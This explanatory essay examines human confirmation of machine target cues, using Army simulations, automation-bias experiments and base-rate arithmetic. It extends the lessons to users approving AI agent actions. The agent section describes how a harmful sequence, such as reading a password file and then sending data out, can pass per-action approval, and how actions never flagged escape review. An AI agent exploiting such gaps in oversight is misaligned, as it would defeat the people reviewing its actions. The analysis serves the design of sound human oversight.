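# Lessons from target cueing for human oversight of general AI systems

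## What target cueing is and what the confirming human is for

In target cueing, a machine marks possible targets in sensor data and a human reviewer confirms or rejects each mark. The mark, or cue, may be a box around a warm shape in a thermal image, a label on a radar display or an entry in a list. The US Army has tested such systems since the early 1980s, and the same arrangement is now used well beyond the military. Software marks suspicious patches on mammograms for a radiologist, classifiers flag posts for a moderator, and AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a command line) propose commands for a user to approve.

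### From sensor image to cue

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and classify possible targets in sensor data without a human. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) traces the field's history to the detection of enemy aircraft in Second World War radar data. Deep learning researchers usually call the same task object detection and classification.

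Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, sets out the usual steps. The software first removes noise from the image and steadies it. It then picks out regions of interest, which are patches that move or stand out from their surroundings. It extracts features from each region and compares them with stored templates or models of known targets. Finally, it assigns a label, which can be coarse or fine. In ground combat, "classification" separates tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, "recognition" separates a tank from a truck, and "identification" separates an M1 tank from a T72. The software produces a list of candidates, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, and can rank them from most to least likely.

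In the early 1980s engineers chose the features largely by intuition. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) mentions perimeter length and height-to-length ratio as examples. Those early programs found at most 70% of targets in low clutter (everything in the scene that the observer is not looking for), and they were little better than guessing at recognising what they had found. Template matching later raised detection to around 80% in low to medium clutter. Neural networks now learn the features from data, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) traces this shift in radar imagery. The soldier usually sees the output as a coloured box on the display. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army study, gives You Only Look Once, a widely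 used family of general-purpose object detectors, as its example of the underlying software.

### Why armies kept a person in the process

The original problem was that thermal imagers, image intensifiers and lasers gave soldiers more data than they could search in the time they had. Ratches and colleagues compare the soldiers to a radiologist with a growing pile of scans. Full automation would have solved this, but in 1997 it was "still an unattainable goal", so the Army laboratories worked mostly on aided target recognition, in which the same kind of software advises a human, who decides on each detection.

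False alarms were the main obstacle. Walters gave the same fairly uncluttered images to human observers and a range of recognition systems. Detection rates were nearly equal, at 68% for the humans and 69% for the machines, but the machines averaged 8.2 false alarms per square degree and the humans 0.23. Over a view ten degrees by ten, that is about 820 false alarms against 23. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, since Ratches and colleagues also say that experimenters had told human observers to respond only when they were highly certain. But instructions alone are unlikely to account for a 35-fold difference. The machines matched people at labelling when there were three possible answers, but with eight, the machines were right 29% of the time and the people 59%.

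Nobody could predict where a system would fail, either. One example in the review is the American desert seen in infrared, which is high in clutter for someone looking for men, because cacti look like men, but very low in clutter for someone looking for vehicles. There was no agreed measure of clutter, so trained observers graded scenes by eye as low, medium or high. In 2011, Ratches still listed the lack of such a measure among the field's main limitations, and thought that aided recognition might be "the best we can hope for".

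Ratches reports that people working with a cueing system acquired targets roughly ten times faster than people working alone. The division of labour is sensible because the software searches quickly and the human, who discriminates better, checks what it finds. But the time saved comes from the human not examining most of the scene, and every second spent checking a cue reduces that saving. The technical reviews mostly pass over this tension. Ratches warns that operators can spend so long examining false alarms that they switch the system off. A commander who wants to keep the speed could instead have operators check less. The 1997 review lists as a benefit that the human can take on other tasks or a heavier workload, but those compete with checking for the operator's attention.

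### Approving, vetoing and watching

People use "human in the loop" to describe at least three different jobs. The clearest way to distinguish them is by what happens if the person does nothing.

If the human must approve an action, the system waits at a confirmation step and may not proceed until they say yes. If the human may veto the action, the system carries on unless they intervene, so they have to notice the problem and act before the harm occurs. If the human only watches, they cannot stop the event, but they can report what went wrong and perhaps get the system changed.

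American policy on weapons draws similar lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the popular phrases to the official categories. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop" and engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human "on the loop" can monitor and halt an engagement. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention, whether or not anyone is watching. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classifies "cuing potential targets to operators" as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select each target.

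That definition specifies who decides, but not how much time the operator must have or what evidence the operator must see. Elsewhere the directive requires training, a readable interface and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend more on procedure than on hardware. A homing missile that locks on after launch qualifies if its users' tactics maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view are ones an operator picked.

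Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate these categories, which could be dangerous in deployment. The directive's wording may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

The confirming human is there to catch the machine's errors and to be the person who made the decision, which matters for law and for command. An operator who presses "approve" on everything performs only the second function, but can look identical from the outside to one who performs both.

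### Hits, misses and base rates

Measuring how well a reviewer catches the machine's errors requires a few terms. A hit is a real target the machine flags, a miss is a real target it fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless object it flags. A reviewer can also miss a target by rejecting a correct flag. The detection threshold is how much evidence it takes for the machine to flag something. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms, a trade-off engineers plot as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so getting more hits without more false alarms takes a better algorithm or new information, such as a second sensor.

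The base rate, the share of all cases that really are targets, is the term people most often leave out. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose a scene holds 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. The machine flags 90% of the targets and 5% of everything else. Those sound like good figures. They give 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only 27% of the flags are right. In general, with hit rate $h$, false-flag rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the share of flags that are correct is

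$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

The same machine's flags would be right 82% of the time if 200 of the 1,000 objects were targets, but less than 4% of the time if only two were. An accuracy figure from a test with many targets is therefore a poor guide to a setting where they are rare.

Now add a reviewer, who for simplicity accepts all 18 correct flags.

| Share of false flags the reviewer rejects | False flags approved | Share of approvals that are real targets | Targets never flagged |
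|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 5 | 79% | 2 |
| 50% | about 25 | 42% | 2 |
| None | 49 | 27% | 2 |

A careful reviewer makes a large difference here, but an organisation chart would look the same for the top and bottom rows. To know which row a real system is in, somebody has to measure how often its reviewers reject wrong flags.

The reviewer cannot change the last column, because a confirmation step filters only what the machine shows. Two targets never reached the reviewer, and checking the other 67 items more carefully will not recover them. *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) reports that more than half of the targets missed with a simulated helicopter's aided systems had never appeared on the aviator's display.

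Lowering the threshold reduces missed targets but gives the reviewer many more false flags. If the machine now flags 95% of targets and 20% of everything else, it misses one target instead of two, but the reviewer's queue grows from 67 items to 215, of which 9% are real targets. A reviewer who still rejects 90% of false flags would approve about 20 of them, and a reviewer with three times the work will probably be less careful than that.

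A reviewer could also search the rest of the scene unaided, but that is the slow job the machine was meant to take over, and the cues can interfere with the search. The 2022 Army study cites earlier research in which conspicuous cues drew people's attention away from unexpected targets, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. The display's layout can also make searching harder. ATLAS, an Army system built on aided recognition, sends the soldier a picture of each possible target, and selecting the picture swings the soldier's sensor feed to that spot. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare* quotes a member of the project saying that soldiers testing a virtual prototype easily lost track of where they had been scanning. The developers responded by returning the view to its earlier position after each check.

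### The same arrangement with AI classifiers and agents

An AI classifier that screens posts or transactions has almost the same structure as the example. It has a threshold, it usually looks for something rare, and the moderator or analyst sees the items it flags. With agents, the agent or a separate filter selects which actions to put before the user, and actions that run without an approval request correspond to the two unflagged targets. The military and agent cases have also begun to merge. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) reported on one such tool, along with continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

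The most serious mistake a reviewer can make differs between targeting and agent oversight. In targeting, it is approving a false flag, which may lead to an attack on the wrong object. When a filter looks for harmful agent actions, it is approving a correct flag, which lets a harmful action run. Using the same numbers as before, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the filter holds 67 for approval, including 18 of the harmful ones. A user who approves everything lets those 18 run, along with the two the filter missed. Yet approval is the right answer for the other 49 requests, and if the agent asked about every action, with no filter, approval would be right 98% of the time. The targeting reviewer in the example should reject most of what appears, whereas the agent's user should approve most requests while staying alert for the harmful ones.

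The comparison is also limited because an agent's actions are open-ended. In the Army's eight-class test, evaluators could tabulate every way of confusing one vehicle with another, but nobody can list everything an agent might propose. An agent can write a command that nobody has written before, and changing one character in a command can alter what it deletes. An error rate measured on a test set may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's errors on the next task.

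Agent actions also come in sequences, and the risk of one action can depend on those before it. In target cueing, whether an object in a thermal image is a tank doesn't depend on the previous image. For an agent, reading a password file and sending data to an outside server may each be a normal part of repairing a program, but doing one after the other may leak the passwords. A user who judges each request separately could have good reason to approve both.

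Finally, the item on the screen may not show the harm. A request to run a script called "cleanup" displays the script's name, but its effects depend on its contents and perhaps on the state of a database on another machine. Targeting has this problem too. Ratches named identifying hostile intent as one of the hardest tasks for aided recognition, and an image good enough to confirm "person" or "truck" may not be enough to determine intent. Still, the targeting reviewer usually has a picture of what they must judge, while the agent's user may have only a description of an action that takes effect elsewhere.

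## A 1994 Army simulation of aided targeting

The simulation that De Maio and Becker reported in 1994 produced one of the more encouraging results on human confirmation. Helicopter aviators used a cueing system that missed many targets and flagged many rocks and wrecks, yet the target lists they sent were about as accurate as the ones they made by hand. It is less clear how much of this was due to confirming the system's cues, because the aviators also searched a good deal on their own and the test was easy in several ways.

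### The task and the simulated aid

Twelve operational pilots of the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter took part in the simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. They used the display planned for the Comanche, a scout and attack helicopter that the Army was developing. In each run, the simulated aircraft flew itself to a hiding place, rose to a hover facing the target area and stayed there for as long as the pilot needed. The pilot had to find the military vehicles, label each one as specifically as possible and send a list of their types and positions.

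In manual runs, the aviator steered a thermal camera over the scene, switching between medium and narrow views, and touched each vehicle on the screen to label it. In aided runs, the machine scanned a strip 45 degrees wide and 6 degrees high by itself. The aviator then dropped back behind cover, accepted or rejected each detection, and labelled those accepted. One aided system used the thermal camera alone, and the other combined it with the Longbow radar.

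The scenes held 0, 6, 10 or 14 vehicles, plus non-targets such as rocks, dead trees, cows and wrecked tanks. A random draw, rather than recognition software, decided whether the aid flagged each object, with an average probability of 60% at the high detection threshold and 90% at the low one. At a given distance, the aid was as likely to flag a non-target as a target. To imitate a poorer detector, De Maio and Becker put more non-targets in the scene.

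| Aided system | Threshold | Average chance of flagging an object | Non-targets in the scene | Average false flags per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | High | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Camera and radar | Low | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Camera only | High | 60% | 6 | 3.6 |
| Camera only | Low | 90% | 22 | 19.8 |

Manual scenes also had 22 non-targets. The aid suggested a label for each object it flagged, using "tracked" or "wheeled" with the camera alone and finer categories such as "tank" or "truck" with the radar. In both cases, the label was right only 60% of the time. Each aviator was supposed to do two runs with each combination of system, threshold and number of vehicles. The statistical tables cover 422 runs and appear to include 11 of the 12 aviators.

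### Picture tiles and full frames

The review started with tiles, or "chips", each a small thermal image of one detection. The screen showed six at a time, beginning with those the aid was most likely to detect. The aviator touched "yes" or "no" for each tile. A "no" dismissed the detection, while a "yes" brought up the aid's suggested label and the alternatives. After the aviator had dealt with one group, the next appeared.

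This worked quickly, but there were at most 18 tiles because flight-qualified hardware then had limited memory and processing power. From the 19th detection on, the aviator had to use the full frames, which were 92 thermal images that together made up the whole scan. A grid underneath showed which frames contained detections, and brackets marked each detection within a frame. The aviator could let the display advance through all the frames, at 20 seconds each, or only through those with detections, or could move up, down, left and right by hand.

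The frames were also the only place where an aviator could find a target the machine had not flagged. The aviator could select any object in a frame, flagged or not, by touching it, then label it and add it to the list. But a complete automatic pass through 92 frames would have taken about half an hour, and the average run took four minutes.

In practice, aviators cleared the tiles and then visited any remaining detections in the frames, adding unflagged targets they came across on the way. They finished by looking around the edges of the main group of vehicles. De Maio and Becker say they searched no further because stepping through frames was slow and took a lot of manual work.

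### Exposure time and working time

Average exposure, the time the helicopter was in view of the target area, fell from 258 seconds in manual runs to between 37 and 61 seconds in aided runs, a large benefit for a crew that may be under fire. (The report's discussion gives a manual average of over six minutes, but 258 seconds fits the averages in its appendix.)

The shorter exposure, though, came more from moving the work than from reducing it. An aided crew was exposed only while the aircraft rose, the machine scanned and the aircraft descended, and the aviator did most of the judging behind cover. The time needed to finish the list hardly changed, with the appendix giving an average of 237 seconds for aided runs and 258 by hand. Aviators finished more than 50 seconds sooner with camera and radar combined than with the other systems, but were no faster with the camera alone than with no aid.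 The roughly tenfold speed-up that Ratches reported in 2011 is hard to reconcile with these figures, unless it leaves out most of the checking.

False alarms explain much of the difference between the two aided systems. Aviators took about 7.9 seconds per object on average, the kind of figure that reviewer workload models start from. Rejecting a non-target took less time than accepting a target because it needed no label. More false alarms therefore lowered the average time per decision but raised the total time. Judged only by seconds per decision, reviewers would have seemed more efficient with the worse detector.

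When queues were long, some detections also did not fit in the tiles and had to be handled in the frames. In the busiest condition the machine produced about 32 detections, 20 of them false, and only 18 fitted in the tiles. Across the aided runs, aviators spent more than twice as long in the frames as in the tiles but processed fewer targets in the frames. They spent some of that time searching for unflagged targets and checking the finished list. Even allowing for this, De Maio and Becker calculate that aviators spent at least as long processing targets in the frames as in the tiles.

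### What the aviators missed

The aviators missed 42 of 3,095 targets, or 1.4%, and the miss rate did not differ between systems. The aid, averaged over both thresholds, failed to flag about a quarter of the targets, or roughly 600 vehicles in the aided runs. The aviators found nearly all of these themselves. Reviewers who only answered "yes" or "no" to the aid's detections would have missed all of the unflagged vehicles. So the low miss rate is at least as much a result of the aviators' own search as of the confirmation step.

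The vehicles' realistic formations probably helped. An aviator who had found most of a company through the tiles knew roughly where to look for the rest, but a vehicle well away from the others was harder to find this way.

The misses also had different causes. In manual runs, every target crossed the aviator's screen at some point, so the aviator missed a target only by overlooking or misjudging it. In aided runs, more than half of the missed targets never appeared on the screen, because the machine had not flagged them and the aviator had not opened the frames that contained them.

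Sample scans in the appendix show how much the search shrank with aided targeting. The assigned area was 270 square degrees. In the manual samples, the aviators covered between 150 and more than 400 square degrees, so some searched well beyond their assigned area. In the three aided samples, they covered between 48 and slightly over 100, and each sample contains targets that the aviator never saw.

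This narrowing resembles attentional tunnelling, but De Maio and Becker blame the display, and call the need to sort through 92 frames a design flaw. They tested only one interface, so their data cannot show which explanation is right. Still, the display probably accounts for most of the effect. The same aviators searched widely when they had a medium view they could sweep across the scene. The frames offered no equivalent, and aviators complained that the picture was fragmented.

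Lowering the threshold left fewer targets unseen but greatly increased review time. De Maio and Becker argue that designers should improve the display before looking for the best threshold, because a low threshold partly made up for a display that was hard to search. They propose tiles for every detection and wider views for searching the whole scene. They also propose a set of tiles showing the detections the aviator had not accepted, so that aviators could check their decisions. These suggestions seem good, but the simulation did not test any of them.

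### Why most false flags did not mislead them

Aided aviators accepted about 0.7 non-targets per run, in scenes where the machine raised about seven false flags on average. They therefore rejected roughly 90% of the false flags, though the exact share is uncertain because aviators could also accept non-targets that the machine had not flagged. Most of the mistakes involved wrecked vehicles. A flag from the machine did not make aviators more likely to accept rocks, trees or cows as targets.

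The likely reason is that they could check each flag themselves. The tile showed a clear thermal image of the object, in which a cow looks different from a tank, and they had trained on this imagery until both they and the test administrator considered them proficient. Rejecting flags was also a routine part of the job, because on average more than half of all flags were false, and in the scenes without vehicles all of them were.

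Wrecked tanks look very much like working ones, and the picture was not enough to tell them apart. The finding that flags did not sway the aviators does not cover wrecked tanks. Aviators differed strongly in how many non-targets they accepted, but not measurably in how many targets they missed.

De Maio and Becker conclude that aid did not reduce accuracy, which is fair as a comparison with manual targeting. But over all the runs, aided and manual, aviators accepted about 340 non-targets. This was roughly one in ten of the objects they accepted, and eight times the number of targets they missed. They accepted the fewest non-targets with the camera-and-radar system, but its scenes also contained the fewest. A real landscape would contain rocks and wrecks whatever the sensor, and an aviator searching the frames would still come across them.

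The most serious targeting errors, attacks on friendly or civilian vehicles, could not occur in this test. The targets included American M1 tanks and Humvees as well as Soviet T72s, so aviators did not have to tell friend from enemy, and there were no civilian vehicles. Aviators only had to confirm that an object was a working military vehicle, which is much easier than deciding whether to attack it.

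### How favourable the conditions were

De Maio and Becker describe their test conditions as "relatively benign". The vehicles stood still and contrasted strongly with the background in the thermal image. The aircraft flew automatically, so the aviator had only one task, and the review had no time limit.

The machine's false alarms were also unusually few, and they fell only on objects that the experimenters had placed, never on a warm patch of bare ground. Even the worst setting produced only 0.07 false alarms per square degree. At the average rate of the real systems that Ratches and colleagues reviewed, the aviator would have had to reject about 2,200 false alarms in the same strip instead of 20. *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, a study that used an emulated recognition system, suggests that people lose interest at a far lower rate than that. Its subjects saw obvious tactical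 value only in systems with at most 0.167 false alarms per square degree and a detection rate of at least 70%. All of the 1994 settings met the false-alarm limit, but the detection rate at the high threshold was only 60%.

Harder scenes would have affected both the machine and the human. In the laboratory results of Ratches and colleagues, clutter lowered one modern algorithm's maximum detection rate by up to 40% and made false alarms much worse. The Comanche's own aided detection was later found to be "outstanding" in known terrain in the laboratory but could degrade in complex clutter, according to *Comanche (RAH-66)*, a Pentagon test report for fiscal year 2003. In scenes where the software struggles, the aviator may also no longer be able to tell a rock from a truck at a glance.

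The experimenters also required aviators to reject each false detection explicitly, because they needed the data. De Maio and Becker recommend replacing this requirement with a "no-target" default, which they expect would save time with little or no effect on accuracy. A default of "no" is the safer one for a weapon, since an object that the aviator ignores stays off the list. But it would make a detection that the aviator had examined and rejected indistinguishable from one that nobody had looked at, so a real target could go unnoticed. It would also remove the record of whether reviewers are catching the machine's errors.

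De Maio and Becker expect the pressure of battle to magnify the benefits of aid. This is plausible for exposure, because a crew under fire might have to split a four-minute manual search into several shorter looks. But the benefit to accuracy could well shrink. An aviator in a hurry would probably answer the tiles, as the system prompted, and skip the tedious search through the frames, where the unflagged targets were. With clear pictures and enough time, the aviators were good at rejecting the machine's false alarms, but even then its detections largely determined where in the scene they looked.

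## Laboratory experiments on cues that are sometimes wrong

Psychologists have also tested cueing in harder conditions than those of the 1994 simulation. They choose when the cue is wrong and count how often people follow it. People in these experiments accept wrong cues, overlook things the machine did not cue, and ignore correct cues because earlier ones were false alarms. A design change that reduces one of these errors can increase another, and a single accuracy figure for the person and machine together can hide that trade-off.

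### Overlooking what the machine did not cue

Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens ran several of the early experiments at the University of Illinois. In 1999 they and F. J. Seagull had people search terrain for hidden targets through see-through helmet displays, while also doing a monitoring task on the display. Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This distraction was smaller when people used a handheld display.

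In a 2001 experiment, 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were right either every time or 75% of the time. The cues again helped participants find expected targets but made them worse at finding unexpected ones, and both effects shrank when the cues were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) also reports that when an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people noticed it more often if the cues were only partly reliable.

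This attentional tunnelling is partly sensible, because someone whose cues are always right has little reason to look elsewhere, except for things the aid wasn't built to find. But it also means a more accurate aid can leave people less likely to notice a rare target that the aid misses.

In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) describe their earlier experiment in which participants acted as a tank gunner while also operating a ground robot. Reliable cues to hostile targets helped participants find more of them, but participants then noticed fewer civilians, whom the system did not cue. Chen and Terrence think the cues let participants switch between the two jobs more efficiently, which left less time to look around the gunner's scene.

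Later evidence for tunnelling is weaker. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, the first on a desktop screen, the second with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real scene, and the third in virtual reality. People looked for a routine target, which the display sometimes cued, and for a less expected but more important target, which it never cued. In all three experiments, they missed the important target somewhat more often when the routine one was cued. The pooled difference could be due to chance (p = .14), but its 95% confidence interval ran from about one percentage point fewer misses to ten points more, so a substantial effect is still possible.

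The forty soldiers in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* also showed little sign of tunnelling. They judged whether an approaching figure was friend or enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian, and did about equally well with a bright box around the figure, a soft glow or no cue. But the figure walked down a central corridor, so the soldiers probably didn't need a cue to find it. Tunnelling seems most likely when the search is hard and the cue saves a lot of effort, which is also when people most want a cue.

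### Accepting a wrong cue

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, start from a simple model of unaided search. A person inspects $n$ objects one at a time, spends $T$ seconds on each and finds the target, on average, halfway through. The search then takes

$$a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

seconds, where $a$ is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A cue that points straight at the target reduces this to $a + T$. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with cues that were always right, search time fell from about 10 seconds to 5, of which $a$ made up 4.6. So nearly all the time that remains goes on confirming and responding, and anyone who wants to go faster still has to cut the checking.

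In the 2023 experiment, 56 psychology students wore an augmented-reality headset. They studied a picture of an object made of five coloured blocks, then looked for that object among 48 similar ones in a room. Sometimes they had no help. At other times the headset showed an arrow pointing at the object, a small map marking its position, or the picture itself, which stayed in view throughout the search.

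For half of the students, the aid failed on two of the twelve searches (17%) with each type of cue. On those searches, the room contained a lookalike instead of the target, and the arrow and the map pointed to the lookalike. The right response was to report that the target was absent. The instructions warned these students, partly in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

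| | Arrow | Picture of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the target was there | 89% | 80% |
| Right answers when only the lookalike was there | 13% | 43% |
| Average time on lookalike searches, wrong answers | 11 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average time on lookalike searches, right answers | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |

(At one point the paper gives 57% as the share of right answers with the picture on lookalike searches, but that is the error rate.)

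Without a cue, the students were right 65% of the time. The arrow made them about 10 seconds faster and more accurate on average, but they nearly always followed it when it was wrong. The results with the map were almost the same. Warden and colleagues call this automation bias, which here means following the machine's advice without properly checking it. They connect it to the "lumberjack" principle (taller trees fall harder) that the more an aid helps when it is right, the more harm it does when it is wrong.

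The times in the table suggest one reason. A student who accepted the arrow's choice finished in 11 seconds, while a student who caught the mistake took almost four times as long. After rejecting the lookalike, the student still had to check that none of the other objects matched. Some people will agree with a machine just because disagreeing takes that much more work.

The comparison between arrow and picture is imperfect because the picture was never false in the way the arrow was. On lookalike searches, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, but the picture still showed the right one, which was not in the room. The result is therefore better evidence that people catch more mistakes when they can compare the candidate with a reference image than that they are more sceptical of a wrong picture than of a wrong arrow. Even with the reference image in view, they missed more than half of the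 lookalikes.

The 13% figure also comes from only about 56 searches, because each of the 28 students in that group had just two lookalike searches with the arrow. But the gap between 89% and 13% is so large that better data would be unlikely to remove it.

Warden's 2024 experiments tested whether two cues together would make this worse. A double cue gave both the general direction of the target and its exact position. People found targets much faster with double cues than with single ones, and somewhat more accurately. When the cues were wrong, people made slightly more errors with double cues, but the difference was just 0.15 standard deviations and appeared only after Warden pooled the three experiments. So the most helpful cue does not always cause many more errors when it is wrong. The second cue made the target easier to reach but added no evidence about what it was. People followed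 wrong cues far too often, whether single or double.

The 1994 aviators were much better than the students at rejecting false flags, probably because most of the aviators' non-targets looked nothing like a tank. The students had to compare an unfamiliar object with a similar one they had seen for five seconds, and the arrow cueing them was usually right. The wrecked vehicles that misled the aviators also resembled targets.

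### Confidence without accuracy

In the Air Force's radar experiments, cues changed people's confidence more than their performance. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which 12 volunteers, none of whom had used radar operationally, tried to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images taken from an F-15E. Every image contained the launcher, a similar-looking truck and a communications van. The volunteers saw 180 images without cues and the same 180 with four cue boxes each, placed by a real detection algorithm. One of the boxes marked the launcher in two thirds of the images, and all four were on background in the rest.

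The volunteers located the launcher 79% of the time both with and without cues, and took about five and a half seconds either way. But their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose from 4.1 without cues to 4.4 with them. The rise was largest at the most cluttered site, where confidence went from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy was 63% without cues and 62% with them.

See and colleagues treat the extra confidence as a benefit because they prefer a confident operator to an equally accurate one who lacks faith in their abilities. That may be true of a pilot who has to act quickly, but extra confidence is a drawback in someone whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes, because doubt prompts a second look or a call to somebody else. A commander told that the operator is "fairly sure" also learns less if the cue boxes produced part of that certainty.

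See and colleagues also conclude that bad cues are worse than none, because accuracy was only 71% when all four boxes were false. But they compared this with the average accuracy for all 180 uncued images, not with accuracy on the same images without cues. The algorithm probably failed on images in which the launcher was harder to see, and people would have done worse on those anyway. False cues may well have misled the volunteers, but the published averages don't separate the effect of the cues from the difficulty of the images.

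### Too many false alarms or too many misses

Two aids that are right equally often can still lead people to behave quite differently, depending on where the designers set the detection threshold. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the aid gives no alert. False alarms should lower compliance and misses should lower reliance, because people learn from each kind of error when not to trust the aid.

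Chen and Terrence compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a miss-prone aid, using 24 students in their gunner-and-robot simulation. Each drive passed ten hostile targets and ten civilians. The false-alarm-prone aid cued all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alerts. The miss-prone aid gave no false alerts but cued only two of the ten targets. Both were right in 12 cases out of 20, so both counted as 60% reliable.

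With the false-alarm-prone aid, students found about 66% of the hostile targets, even though the aid had cued every one. With the miss-prone aid, they found about 55%, most of them without help. They also noticed more civilians with the miss-prone aid, about 49% compared with 36%, which suggests they were searching the scene more on their own.

These averages combine two groups of students with different results. Students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better with the miss-prone aid. They seem to have discounted the alerts when many were false and searched on their own when many were missing. Students who rated themselves poor at it did better with the false-alarm-prone aid because they followed its alerts, and they did badly when the miss-prone aid gave no alert. Chen and Terrence suggest that such differences may explain why earlier studies disagree. That is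 plausible, but only 12 students used each aid, so the groups divided by attention control were very small.

The earlier studies disagree about how much false alarms affect reliance. Chen and Terrence report that Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance, with little overlap. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both. People who had heard too many false alerts apparently came to distrust the whole system, even when it gave no alert.

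Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, took a more favourable view of false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target as a substitute for flying, while an aid that was right 75% of the time warned them of possible collisions. The aid made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. With more false alarms, pilots complied less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on target better. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted that a slower response might improve accuracy, because a possible collision becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

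That result depends on how common the conflicts were. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course, so even the false-alarm-prone aid was right in 72% of its alerts (42 of 58). Chen and Terrence's false-alarm-prone aid was right in only 56% (10 of 18). If targets were rarer, people would have much better reason to ignore the alerts. Designers usually choose a low threshold because a miss seems worse than a false alarm. But a reviewer who has stopped taking alerts seriously may still miss the targets that the low threshold catches.

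### Does an aid stop helping below 70% reliability?

A synthesis by Wickens and Dixon put the "cross-over point" at a reliability of 0.70, below which an aid was worse than none. Chen and Terrence, who quote it, add that operators often ignore alerts below that level. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same work, say that people may keep depending on an aid below about 75% reliability even when they would do better without it. Continued dependence explains the harm better, because someone who ignored a bad aid completely would do about as well as someone without one, apart from the distraction.

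The Air Force result fits the figure, since that aid marked the launcher in 67% of images and made no difference to accuracy. But See and colleagues also review experiments that do not fit. In one by Weisgerber and Savage, people identified ships from seven classes, and a machine suggestion helped even when it was right only half the time. Advice that accurate is quite informative when there are seven possible answers, though it would be useless for a yes-or-no question.

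A little algebra shows why no single figure can hold everywhere. Let $c$ be people's accuracy when the cue is right, $w$ their accuracy when it is wrong, and $u$ their accuracy with no cue. If those stay fixed, the aid breaks even at a reliability of

$$r^* = \frac{u - w}{c - w}$$

For the arrow in the 2023 experiment, this is (65 − 13) / (89 − 13), or 68%, close to the figure in the synthesis. If the students had been right 80% of the time unaided, with the other figures unchanged, the arrow would have needed to be right 88% of the time to break even. An aid must therefore be more reliable to help people who do better without it, but it can be less reliable if they catch more of its mistakes.

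When targets are rare, an aid can also be highly reliable without being useful. If one case in a hundred is a real target, an aid that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning about poor aids in experiments where targets are common, but it is not a safe minimum for approving a system. People can still accept almost every wrong cue from an aid well above 70%, as they did with the arrow, which was 83% reliable.

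### Knowledge of AI and military training

Most of these experiments tested no more than a few dozen people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, with advice from either an AI system or a human. They wanted to know who relies too much on AI in national-security decisions and who rejects it too readily.

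People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the description of the adviser made it sound highly competent.

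This is a reason to be wary of very short training courses, since a person who has just learned what AI can do may be more likely to over-trust it than someone who has learned nothing. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, rather than training anyone, and those people probably differed in education and occupation too. The experiment therefore gives a reason to test training programmes, but it does not show that more training would change a given person's trust in AI in the same way.

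*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a later comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, is more encouraging for armed forces. The Academy group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making, including training specific to AI, can lower the risk. Again, the two groups differ in much more than training, and the results may not carry over to tired operators on a night shift. The paper calls its results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim depends on a narrow definition, because Yeh and Wickens tested military personnel with unreliable cues in 2001.

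### Showing uncertainty, disclosing reliability and judging first

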